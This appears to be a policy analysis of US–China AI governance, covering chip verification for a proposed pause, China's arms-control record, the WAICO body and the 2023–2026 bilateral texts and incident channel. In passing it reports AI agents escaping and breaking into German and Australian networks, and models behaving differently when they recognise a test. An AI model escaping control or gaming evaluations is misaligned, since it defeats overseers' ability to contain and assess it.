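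Plan A assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to stay unaccounted for, which is about 5 per cent of the total and over three times the share in Plan A's estimate. Governments could narrow the difference by demanding sales records that outside researchers cannot see. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. The plan's weakest technical assumption is that the hidden share will be small, as the plan needs it to be.

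Someone could also cheat by training a model on many scattered computers. Ansari reports that developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. The largest such run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The method is therefore of limited use for cheating now, but it will become more useful as training methods improve.

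Money is not the main obstacle. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the initial cost of the monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that they would slow down too. If he is right, the United States could start without inspections in China.

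*AI 2040* predicts that Beijing will accept Plan A because an enforced tie is better than losing. This assumes that the United States will have a large lead in 2029, but China is now only a few months behind. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deeper problem is that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a version that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about which country ends up ahead.

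### Why Beijing hesitates

Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a proposal like Plan A as a covert way to contain it. A pause would stop Chinese developers while they were behind, and a permanent pause would make the American lead permanent. Plan A is meant to address this by letting China catch up, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would allow training to resume.

Openness can also harm the weaker side more. A rival that does not know how many chips China has may overestimate the number, and an honest declaration would end that uncertainty. It would also expose any chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, and Washington could then use the declaration to cut off their suppliers. Any agreement that required declarations would probably need an amnesty for such chips.

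American companies would have more to lose from checks on the models themselves, because their models are better and their methods more valuable. The two countries therefore have different secrets to protect, and each would prefer checks that expose the other's secrets.

Inspection touches sovereignty too, as in Cai's refusal of intrusive audits. China's record suggests that it does not refuse inspection in general.

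### China's record on arms control

No treaty limits the size of China's nuclear arsenal. Beijing has declined to join talks between the United States and Russia on such limits, arguing that both countries have far more weapons. Kimmel describes China as racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from a weaker position, and considers this the closest parallel to AI.

But China has accepted inspections under other agreements. It opens its chemical plants to inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and, like the United States, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites that it has chosen to offer.

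These cases differ from the nuclear talks in what China had to give up. The chemical convention bans the same weapons for every member, so it does not leave China with fewer than its rivals. At nuclear sites, China decides what inspectors may see. The two cases suggest that Beijing is more likely to accept checks when the rules are equal and it no longer feels behind, though neither shows that it would admit foreigners to its most important AI laboratories. By that reasoning, the narrowing gap in AI should make Beijing more willing to discuss verification, just as Washington loses some of the lead it might have traded.

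American conduct also gives China reasons for caution. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Arms control agreements also end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. If a country opened its data centres under an agreement that later ended, its rival would still have what the inspectors had learned.

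### Chinese support for verification

Some prominent Chinese scientists have publicly supported checks on compliance. They meet Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare nuclear treaties. In Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS participants issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for domestic rules and international cooperation to enforce limits on dangerous AI. One limit was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

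IDAIS scientists met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce red lines for AI. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to support independent research into ways of verifying claims about AI safety. Andrew Yao signed both this statement and the earlier one on red lines, and Xue Lan took part in the Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Another dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, again called for red lines, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

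Yao and Xue help lead China's AI safety body, so their support counts for more than that of scientists without official roles. But the statements do not bind Beijing, and supporting research into verification is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

### Trust first, or checks first

Two scholars at the same Tsinghua centre disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. Xiao thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence before they can make real progress. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that people who want to rebuild trust before cooperating have the order wrong. During the Cold War, governments relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants outside parties to run tests that others can repeat, and wants developers to keep records that show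 any tampering. Cryptography could prove what a system had done without revealing its weights.

Dong accepts the main Western premise, that a safety pledge does little to reassure Washington if no outsider can check it. But Dong objects that American institutions write the standards American models must meet to count as safe, and wants both sides to design the checks together. Western advocates of verification could accept that condition, since an agreement would not last if only one side trusted the checks.

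Each scholar is right about a different stage. Governments need some confidence in each other before they let the first inspectors in. But talks alone cannot build enough confidence for a pause, because a country planning to cheat would also be friendly in meetings.

Several Western advocates don't want verification yet. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave treaties and even shared norms for later, and Sheehan expects each country to make its AI safer for its own reasons. Kimmel would start with sharing information. Under these plans, neither country would have to hold back and trust the other to do the same, so there would be little to verify. Their weakness is that if governments wait for a crisis before funding research on verification, they may want a pause they have no way to check. Baker and colleagues warn that companies and governments could get around the technical checks until engineers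 make substantial progress. Governments could fund that work now without negotiating over inspections.

Exchanging testing methods is a possible middle course, which Xiao, MacCarthy and Schonander all support. It needs little trust because each country keeps its models at home. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that unofficial dialogues might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are, but lists model safety evaluations among the topics unlikely to do either. It suggests sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. Tests for dangerous knowledge probably need more care, because questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. The two sides could share how they run and score such a test but keep the questions secret. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except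 AI’s Deadliest Risks* expects some tests to remain classified and scientists to standardise others for international use.

In a good first trial, American and Chinese testers would separately run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare their scores. Matching scores would give each side some evidence that the other's testers were competent and honest. If the scores differed, the two sides could work out the technical reason together without putting any company's secrets at risk. The trial would not reveal what either country was training in private. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even matching scores could misrepresent how it behaves in use.

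## Should the two powers settle AI risk between themselves or with everyone?

American and Chinese officials could run a shared test or an incident channel by themselves, but the accidents of 2026 also affected other countries. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and entered an Australian government service, and a channel between the US and China would not have warned Germany or Australia. Such cases support a Chinese argument that talks between the two powers should serve a system that includes every country. Many Western advocates would rather start with the two powers and add other countries later. The Trump administration also talks to China, but it rejects global rules altogether.

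### The Chinese case for including everyone

The Chinese argument has four steps:

1. AI can harm countries that do not build it.
2. Many of these countries, especially poorer ones, get few of its benefits and have little say in its rules.
3. Governments are unlikely to obey rules that a small club made without them.
4. Talks between China and the United States should therefore feed into rules that all states help to write.

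The state newspaper Economic Daily made the second point in November 2026, arguing that developing countries have far too little representation in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. Xi had made it more forcefully in Shanghai in July, saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that countries must avoid "creating new historical injustice". He presumably meant that poor countries that gained little from earlier technological revolutions could miss this one too. He called for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date", with an important role for the United Nations.

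Xi also offered 5,000 places over five years on AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. China will set up cooperation centres with six groups of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at about seven places per country each year if spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

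China's main achievement at the UN is a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, or giving countries the skills, equipment and tools to use AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, with American support. A few months earlier, China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Each government therefore endorsed the other's favourite theme, but Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

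The third step of the argument is the most doubtful, because rules made by a small group of countries sometimes spread to others. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every state eventually joined. But China attacked the treaty for years as a way to protect the superpowers' monopoly, and joined only in 1992. India and Pakistan never signed, and both built nuclear weapons. This history suggests that a text written by two powers can become a global rule if other countries get something in return, but that the countries most able to break the rule may be the last to accept it.

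### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's largest project for inclusive governance is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025 but did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, CCTV News reported.

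By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later the foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running, according to the business news outlet Yicai. WAICO therefore has no record yet by which to judge it.

Its stated priorities give some idea of what it will do. Xinhua listed three in July:

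- capacity-building, through training, joint research and wider access to AI
- matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN's work on AI and on development.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. But Xinhua reported that membership would place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. That assurance makes WAICO easy to join, but it also makes WAICO unlikely to stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

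### Protection or partners

Schaefer, the analyst at Trivium China, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese chips, models and software. She writes in the DigiChina forum that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been particularly successful. But she thinks this offer is more attractive than most, because many countries cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in making. She will not believe that WAICO is making progress until a broader range of countries signs.

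WAICO's second priority fits her account, since China is the member with the most AI technology to supply. Other members can still benefit even if China's motive is commercial. An official in Tanzania, for example, could take a course and learn how to secure a government network against AI-driven attacks. Not all members repeat Beijing's line, either. Brazil is a founding member, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva went further than WAICO's three priorities in his UN speech in September by calling for regulation of AI and large technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

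China's choice of institution raises more doubt. Its 2023 Initiative supported discussions within the UN on creating an international body to govern AI, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang repeated in 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN, according to MIRI. But WAICO is independent of the UN, as Caixin Global (2026) points out, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify it, which gives Beijing more influence than it would have in an organisation where Washington and the Europeans had an equal say.

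The best evidence on whether Beijing wants wider protection comes from September 2026. Ahead of that month's General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. China may have objected to the wording or to a text written by Europeans, which would be consistent with its views on clubs. But if its main concern were protecting vulnerable countries, it would have had a strong reason to sign or to propose binding measures of its own.

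So far, China's version of inclusiveness has done more to share AI's benefits and win partners than to protect anyone from AI's worst risks. WAICO could change that with little effort, for example by telling its members about dangerous flaws in Chinese models or passing on warnings about escaped AI agents. Small states need such warnings more than large ones because they have fewer specialists to find the problems themselves.

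### Why many Western advocates would start with two

Western advocates give three main reasons for beginning with a small group. Nearly all frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so a rule both accept covers most of the immediate danger. Two governments can also agree faster than 193. The agenda of a large meeting tends to grow until catastrophic risk is one item among many.

The number of governments negotiating can greatly affect the chance of agreement. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each government has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposed text, each decides independently, and all must agree.

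| Group | Calculation | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 0.98² | 96% |
| WAICO's 38 members | 0.98³⁸ | 46% |
| The UN's 193 members | 0.98¹⁹³ | 2% |

In practice, governments influence one another, and diplomats can raise the odds of agreement by weakening the text. This is how the General Assembly can adopt resolutions on AI by consensus, but it also makes such a consensus weak evidence of what members would do if a rule went against their interests. The calculation also makes agreement in the smallest group look too likely, because China and the United States are less likely than most pairs of countries to accept the same text. If each had a 60 per cent chance of accepting it, the calculation would put the chance that both would at 36 per cent.

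Relying on two countries is also risky because a dispute between them can stop all cooperation, as the one over Taiwan stopped several sets of talks in 2022. A wider body can keep working when two of its members disagree, even if it achieves less without them.

Good evidence supports the worry about dilution. The AI Safety Summit, first held at Bletchley Park in 2023, became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The new names reflected a shift in the agenda from the dangers of frontier models to investment, access and development. Sun's proposals for digital education and climate monitoring could draw the official US–China dialogue away from those dangers in the same way.

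But an institution with many members can still hold a meeting on a narrow agenda, so dilution depends on who sets the agenda as well as on how many countries attend. In September France organised a UN Security Council session on the malicious use of AI and loss of control over advanced models. Roytburg reports that Altman, Amodei and Bengio were on the list of speakers, and that France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

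Those who favor starting with limited talks often hope they will lead to broader agreements. The German Marshall Fund expects little from each summit but thinks modest talks now could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later. Kissinger and Allison wanted the two powers to act first, but they also called for an international AI agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. On this view, bilateral talks are a quicker route to the global rules that China says it wants.

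### The American rejection of global rules

President Trump does not share that aim. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the Justice Department would watch for problems. He also mocked people who warn about extinction, saying they were the same ones who had warned about global warming.

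Trump repeated the position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. He described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). But China's account of his meeting with Xi there records him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump wants to deal with China on particular dangers but does not want any wider body to limit American companies.

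An official who hopes for global rules and one who opposes them can therefore support the same incident channel. They would disagree once the channel worked and a country such as Brazil or Germany asked to join. The official who wants global rules would see the request as progress. The other might accept new members as long as the channel only carried information, but would resist if they began to propose limits on AI development.

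Trump's words leave some room for such exchanges. On the day Trump spoke, Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about emerging safety risks. Washington could do that without accepting any global regulator, and it already tests models jointly with Britain.

### European support for the UN and the summits

European governments have supported global processes more consistently than either power. Besides the call for binding measures and the Security Council session, they have hosted two of the main AI summits. They also have an interest in wider rules that has little to do with fairness to poorer countries, because Washington and Beijing could make a deal that affects Europe without consulting it.

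The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025, according to the South Korean outlet inews24. One is an independent scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, that assesses AI's risks and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres now wants a further framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He noted that Cold War rivals had also accepted the need to manage a danger to their existence. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that over 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state have asked the UN for binding limits.

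The UN bodies can inform governments better than they can control them. A scientific panel can give Tanzania and Germany the same account of a danger that American and Chinese officials discuss in private. This is valuable, but neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can order a company to do anything. The Security Council can issue binding orders to states, but the United States and China can each veto them.

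French President Emmanuel Macron also proposed what inews24 describes as a third way. Countries that do not want to depend on the United States or China would pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. This would give them more bargaining power, but it could also make an agreement between the two powers less effective by adding another frontier developer, whose models anyone could download.

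### Whether two powers could bind everyone else

Users have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). That figure must include many repeat downloads, but no agreement between China and the United States could recall the downloaded copies.

The two countries could do much more about the next generation of models, open and closed, if they agreed on a joint rule for testing before release. Beijing might accept limits even without an agreement. Arcesati cites media reports that it may restrict access to some Chinese open-source models, though she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or fear of losing technology.

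Such a rule would work as long as developers elsewhere remained well behind. If training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, a company in France or the United Arab Emirates will eventually be able to build what the two powers have agreed to withhold. An agreement between the two would therefore give them only a limited time to bring in other countries.

A limit on computing power would need other countries' help from the start. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from the Netherlands, and many of the chips run in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Inspectors could not trace the chips without help from those governments. Washington can force some cooperation through its export controls, as its November rule on remote access tries to do in Malaysia. But China says it opposes this kind of coercion, so Beijing could hardly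 rely on it openly to enforce a joint agreement.

### Leaders and followers

Chinese and Western writers agree more about who must lead on AI risk than their slogans suggest. The Chinese state think tank CICIR and the Americans Kissinger and Allison all say that China and the United States must lead. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Anyone who strictly believes that everyone should have an equal voice would object to this, and some Chinese experts have doubts about it. Xue Lan, for example, included bilateral agreements among the fragmented efforts he criticised at the Capitol Hill meeting.

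The remaining disagreement is about what other countries do after the United States and China agree. In the Western plans that start small, other countries mostly join rules that already exist, whereas in the Chinese account they help write them. However, Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. China builds some of the world's best AI, so it would be part of any small group that made the rules.

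One compromise, modeled on the nuclear treaty, is for the two powers to write a first draft that other states can change before it becomes final. An incident channel would be an easy place to try this. Washington and Beijing could set it up between themselves, agree to warn any country that an escaped agent reaches, and let other governments propose changes to the list of events that require a warning. Under this arrangement, Australia would have heard about the break-in to its health statistics service within hours or days, and neither power would have had to accept a global regulator.

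## What have the two governments agreed, and in whose terms?

Washington and Beijing have agreed on little in writing about AI risk, and they have not agreed to warn third countries such as Australia about escaped AI agents. Between November 2023 and November 2026, both governments accepted one multilateral declaration, their officials held two rounds of AI talks, and their presidents discussed AI risk at five meetings. After most of these contacts, each government published its own account. The points the two accounts share are those both governments were willing to affirm publicly. Any other point shows what the government that included it wanted.

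### The Bletchley Declaration

The earliest and strongest text that both governments have accepted is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November 2023. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or through failures to keep a system in line with human intent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration contains nearly all of the Western argument and uses Western vocabulary.

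The declaration also accommodates the Chinese case. The governments recognised that many AI risks are international, promised to support developing countries, and accepted that countries' approaches may differ according to their circumstances and laws. That last point protects sovereignty, without using the word, by letting each government classify risks for itself.

China and the United States stressed different things around the summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the meeting that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, a claim Beijing had made two weeks earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The declaration does not include that claim. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models. This began the work of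 checking what developers do, which is where Western advocates most need China's cooperation.

### Geneva, May 2024

When Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the White House described the planned talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese side announced a dialogue on AI, without limiting it to risk. The difference persisted when the talks took place in Geneva. Researchers at Fudan University write that the two teams discussed risks and "global governance mechanisms", while MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military applications.

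The two governments issued no joint statement, and their separate summaries overlap very little.

| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" | Not mentioned |
| US technology restrictions | Not mentioned | Objected firmly to restrictions on China's AI |
| Global rules | Consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as the main channel |
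| Future talks | Open lines of communication on risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents had agreed |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. They quarrelled over misuse in Geneva because the American side counted the Chinese state among those misusing AI. The topic now looks easy because by 2026 Bessent was talking about criminals and terrorists, whom Beijing could oppose without accusing itself.

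### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the presidents had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and wanted to develop military AI prudently. Human control of that decision is still the only specific limit on what AI may do that both governments have published.

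The limit is narrow because it covers only the decision to launch. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported a missile attack and a president, with eight minutes to decide, ordered a launch, the country would still have kept to the statement because a human made the decision. Neither government proposed a way to check compliance.

The dispute over technology continued at the same meeting. In the Chinese account, Xi listed China's right to development among four red lines. In the American account, Biden said the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security. The two governments still agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that Washington must settle the chip dispute first.

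### Beijing, May 2026

The official talks then stopped until Trump's visit to Beijing. On the flight home Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which ones, he answered only "standard guardrails". He also said that Nvidia's H200 chips had come up.

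China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue four days later, in reply to a question at a press briefing. In the short statement quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo Jiakun spoke of development and governance but did not mention guardrails, chips or any particular danger. His statement suggested talks about AI policy in general, rather than the talks about safety limits that the American remarks had suggested.

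The presidents' wider agreement had the same weakness. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit promised a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' readouts. Liu concluded that the governments meant different things by stability, and that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

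Beijing's later version of the formula, "respect, fairness and reciprocity", adds the word "respect". Chinese diplomats use it to mean, among other things, not interfering in another country's political system and path of development. Adding it brings the sovereignty argument into the general relationship, and so into any AI talks that are part of it.

### Washington, September 2026

Officials held the first session of the new dialogue alongside trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock phrase with no information about their content. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called the new dialogue the two countries' first on AI, although the Fudan researchers count the Geneva meeting as the first.

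On 24 September the two presidents described their aims in very different terms. Hours before they met, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). Xi, standing beside Trump at the White House, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and keep it under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

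Trump was wrong about Xi's position if he meant that Beijing wanted no management of AI, but closer to the truth if he meant that neither government wanted to slow its own developers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that both governments at first attacked American calls to restrain AI. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese officials and state media saw an attempt to help the United States. Xi's phrase "human control" is clearer than "controllable", but it is also easier to accept than it sounds, because it does not commit a developer to any particular safeguard.

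The Chinese readout of the private talks goes further than Trump's post. It says Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two sides should cooperate more. The White House had not published a readout by the following morning. The quotation is good evidence of what Beijing wanted Trump to have said, and he may well have said something similar, but it cannot be exact because he had by then stopped using the term "AI".

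### One dialogue with two names

The formal results came out a day or two later. On AI, the two governments' texts match almost word for word.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
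| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials must have negotiated this wording and then let each side use its own name for the technology. According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use the term in its own text. In November Chinese editors compromised by using "super intelligence" when summarising Trump's remarks and "AI" when summarising Xi's.

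The two names do no harm while everyone knows that the administration uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. But if a future American government went back to the word's ordinary meaning, an official could argue that an incident with a less capable system fell outside the channel.

The phrase "risks and benefits" suits both governments. To Beijing, the benefits mean the right to develop, while to the Trump administration they mean an industry it does not want to restrain. The phrase departs from the American language of 2023, which was about risk and safety, but China did not have to persuade the United States to make that change, because Trump wanted it too.

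The shared wording leaves out human control, which Xi had asked for in public, and misuse, which he had raised in private and which Bessent had made the American priority in May. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House also did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". So the dialogue, as Washington sees it, has no place for the Chinese argument for including every country.

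The AI items were also part of a much larger package. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, continued work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House said China would also import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. In such a package, a government can accept an item it cares little about to get one it wants, so the text alone does not show that the arguments about AI persuaded anyone.

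### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official American description of the dialogue in New York, at the National Committee on US–China Relations. He listed three kinds of work, in prepared remarks that The Straits Times reported:

- exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release
- keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology
- alerting each other directly to serious incidents.

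He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xiao's agenda has much the same aim.

Only the incident channel was in the September text. Bessent introduced the exchange on testing with "we also expect", and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing before release or human authority over important decisions. Chinese officials may well accept both, since Chinese scholars have proposed the first and Xi has asked for something like the second, but for now they are American expectations. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident requires a warning or how to respond to one.

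### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced more claims than agreed texts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

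Trump's descriptions were more ambitious but no more precise. He told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026). He spoke to NBC of "at least minimum guardrails", then added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treats this as an agreement, but Trump described a shared opinion, and the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contains no specific new rules.

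Bessent made the most important claim, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, on American television the next day. But in that interview, as AsiaOne reported it, he described the agreement in three ways that would have very different effects.

| Bessent's description | Could a warship's gun fire by itself at an incoming missile? |
|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | No, unless setting the gun to automatic counts as involvement |
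| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Probably yes |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Yes |

American warships already carry guns that can work this way, so the strictest description would require changes to existing weapons, while the other two might not. All three go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

Xinhua's English report does not mention military use. Human control of AI would include human control of weapons, so Bessent may have been interpreting Xi's broader phrase. Or the presidents may have agreed on something more specific that Beijing chose not to publicise in English. English reports of such meetings can be shorter than the Chinese originals, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. But until a Chinese official repeats the commitment, it has weaker standing than the nuclear statement, which both governments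 published.

In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against them. He saw no conflict between that competition and the agreement on military decisions.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Both September texts give a date for the next exchange, but it is unclear whether a separate session ever took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for one. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's later interview mentions a session of the dialogue, a list of participants or a document.

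The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and it fell within both deadlines. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, and it could hardly have included a technical comparison of how each side tests its models.

China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would soon follow, Ng reported. Nobody has announced an equivalent group for AI. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, which can build trust. That would explain the slower progress on AI, but it would also mean leaving the subject with the gravest risks until later.

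### Which arguments reached the texts

The table sorts the main arguments by how far they got in what the governments published about AI.

| Argument | In a text both accepted | In one government's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Bletchley | |
| The two countries should prevent misuse | Bletchley | US in 2024, China in September 2026 |
| Humans should keep control | Nuclear weapons only, 2024 | China for all AI, US for military decisions, 2026 |
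| Governments should warn each other of incidents | September 2026 | |
| Developers should test models for danger | Bletchley | US, November 2026 |
| AI's benefits matter as well as its risks | Bletchley, September 2026 | |
| Poorer countries and the UN should have a role | Bletchley, in part | China in 2024 |
| Every country has an equal right to develop AI | | China in 2023 |
| Washington should lift its restrictions | | China in 2024 |
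| Outsiders should inspect compliance | | |
| Both countries should limit frontier development | | |

Neither side got its most demanding request. Washington has promised Beijing nothing on chips, and tightened its rules on them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Western advocates of inspections or a slowdown have not persuaded even their own government to ask for either. The two governments agreed to things that are easy to promise, and the incident channel is the only new thing that would have to be built.

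The texts have also become less explicit about danger. At Bletchley both governments agreed to a text that mentioned catastrophic harm, but their September 2026 text mentioned only "risks", even though AI agents had by then broken into real networks. One reason is that British officials who wanted a strong warning drafted the first text, while the second had to suit a president who had called fears about AI a hoax. So a short agreement between the two powers is not necessarily more serious than a long one among 28 countries.

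Trade may also explain much of what happened in 2026. It explains the nuclear statement less well, since Biden and Xi agreed on that without a tariff deal. Human control has come up under two American presidents, and in Chinese accounts of both the September and the November meetings, which suggests that Beijing cares about the phrase for its own sake. The incident channel does not yet have a similar record. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If officials kept building the channel during a new tariff dispute, that would be much better evidence that both governments want it than anything they have signed.
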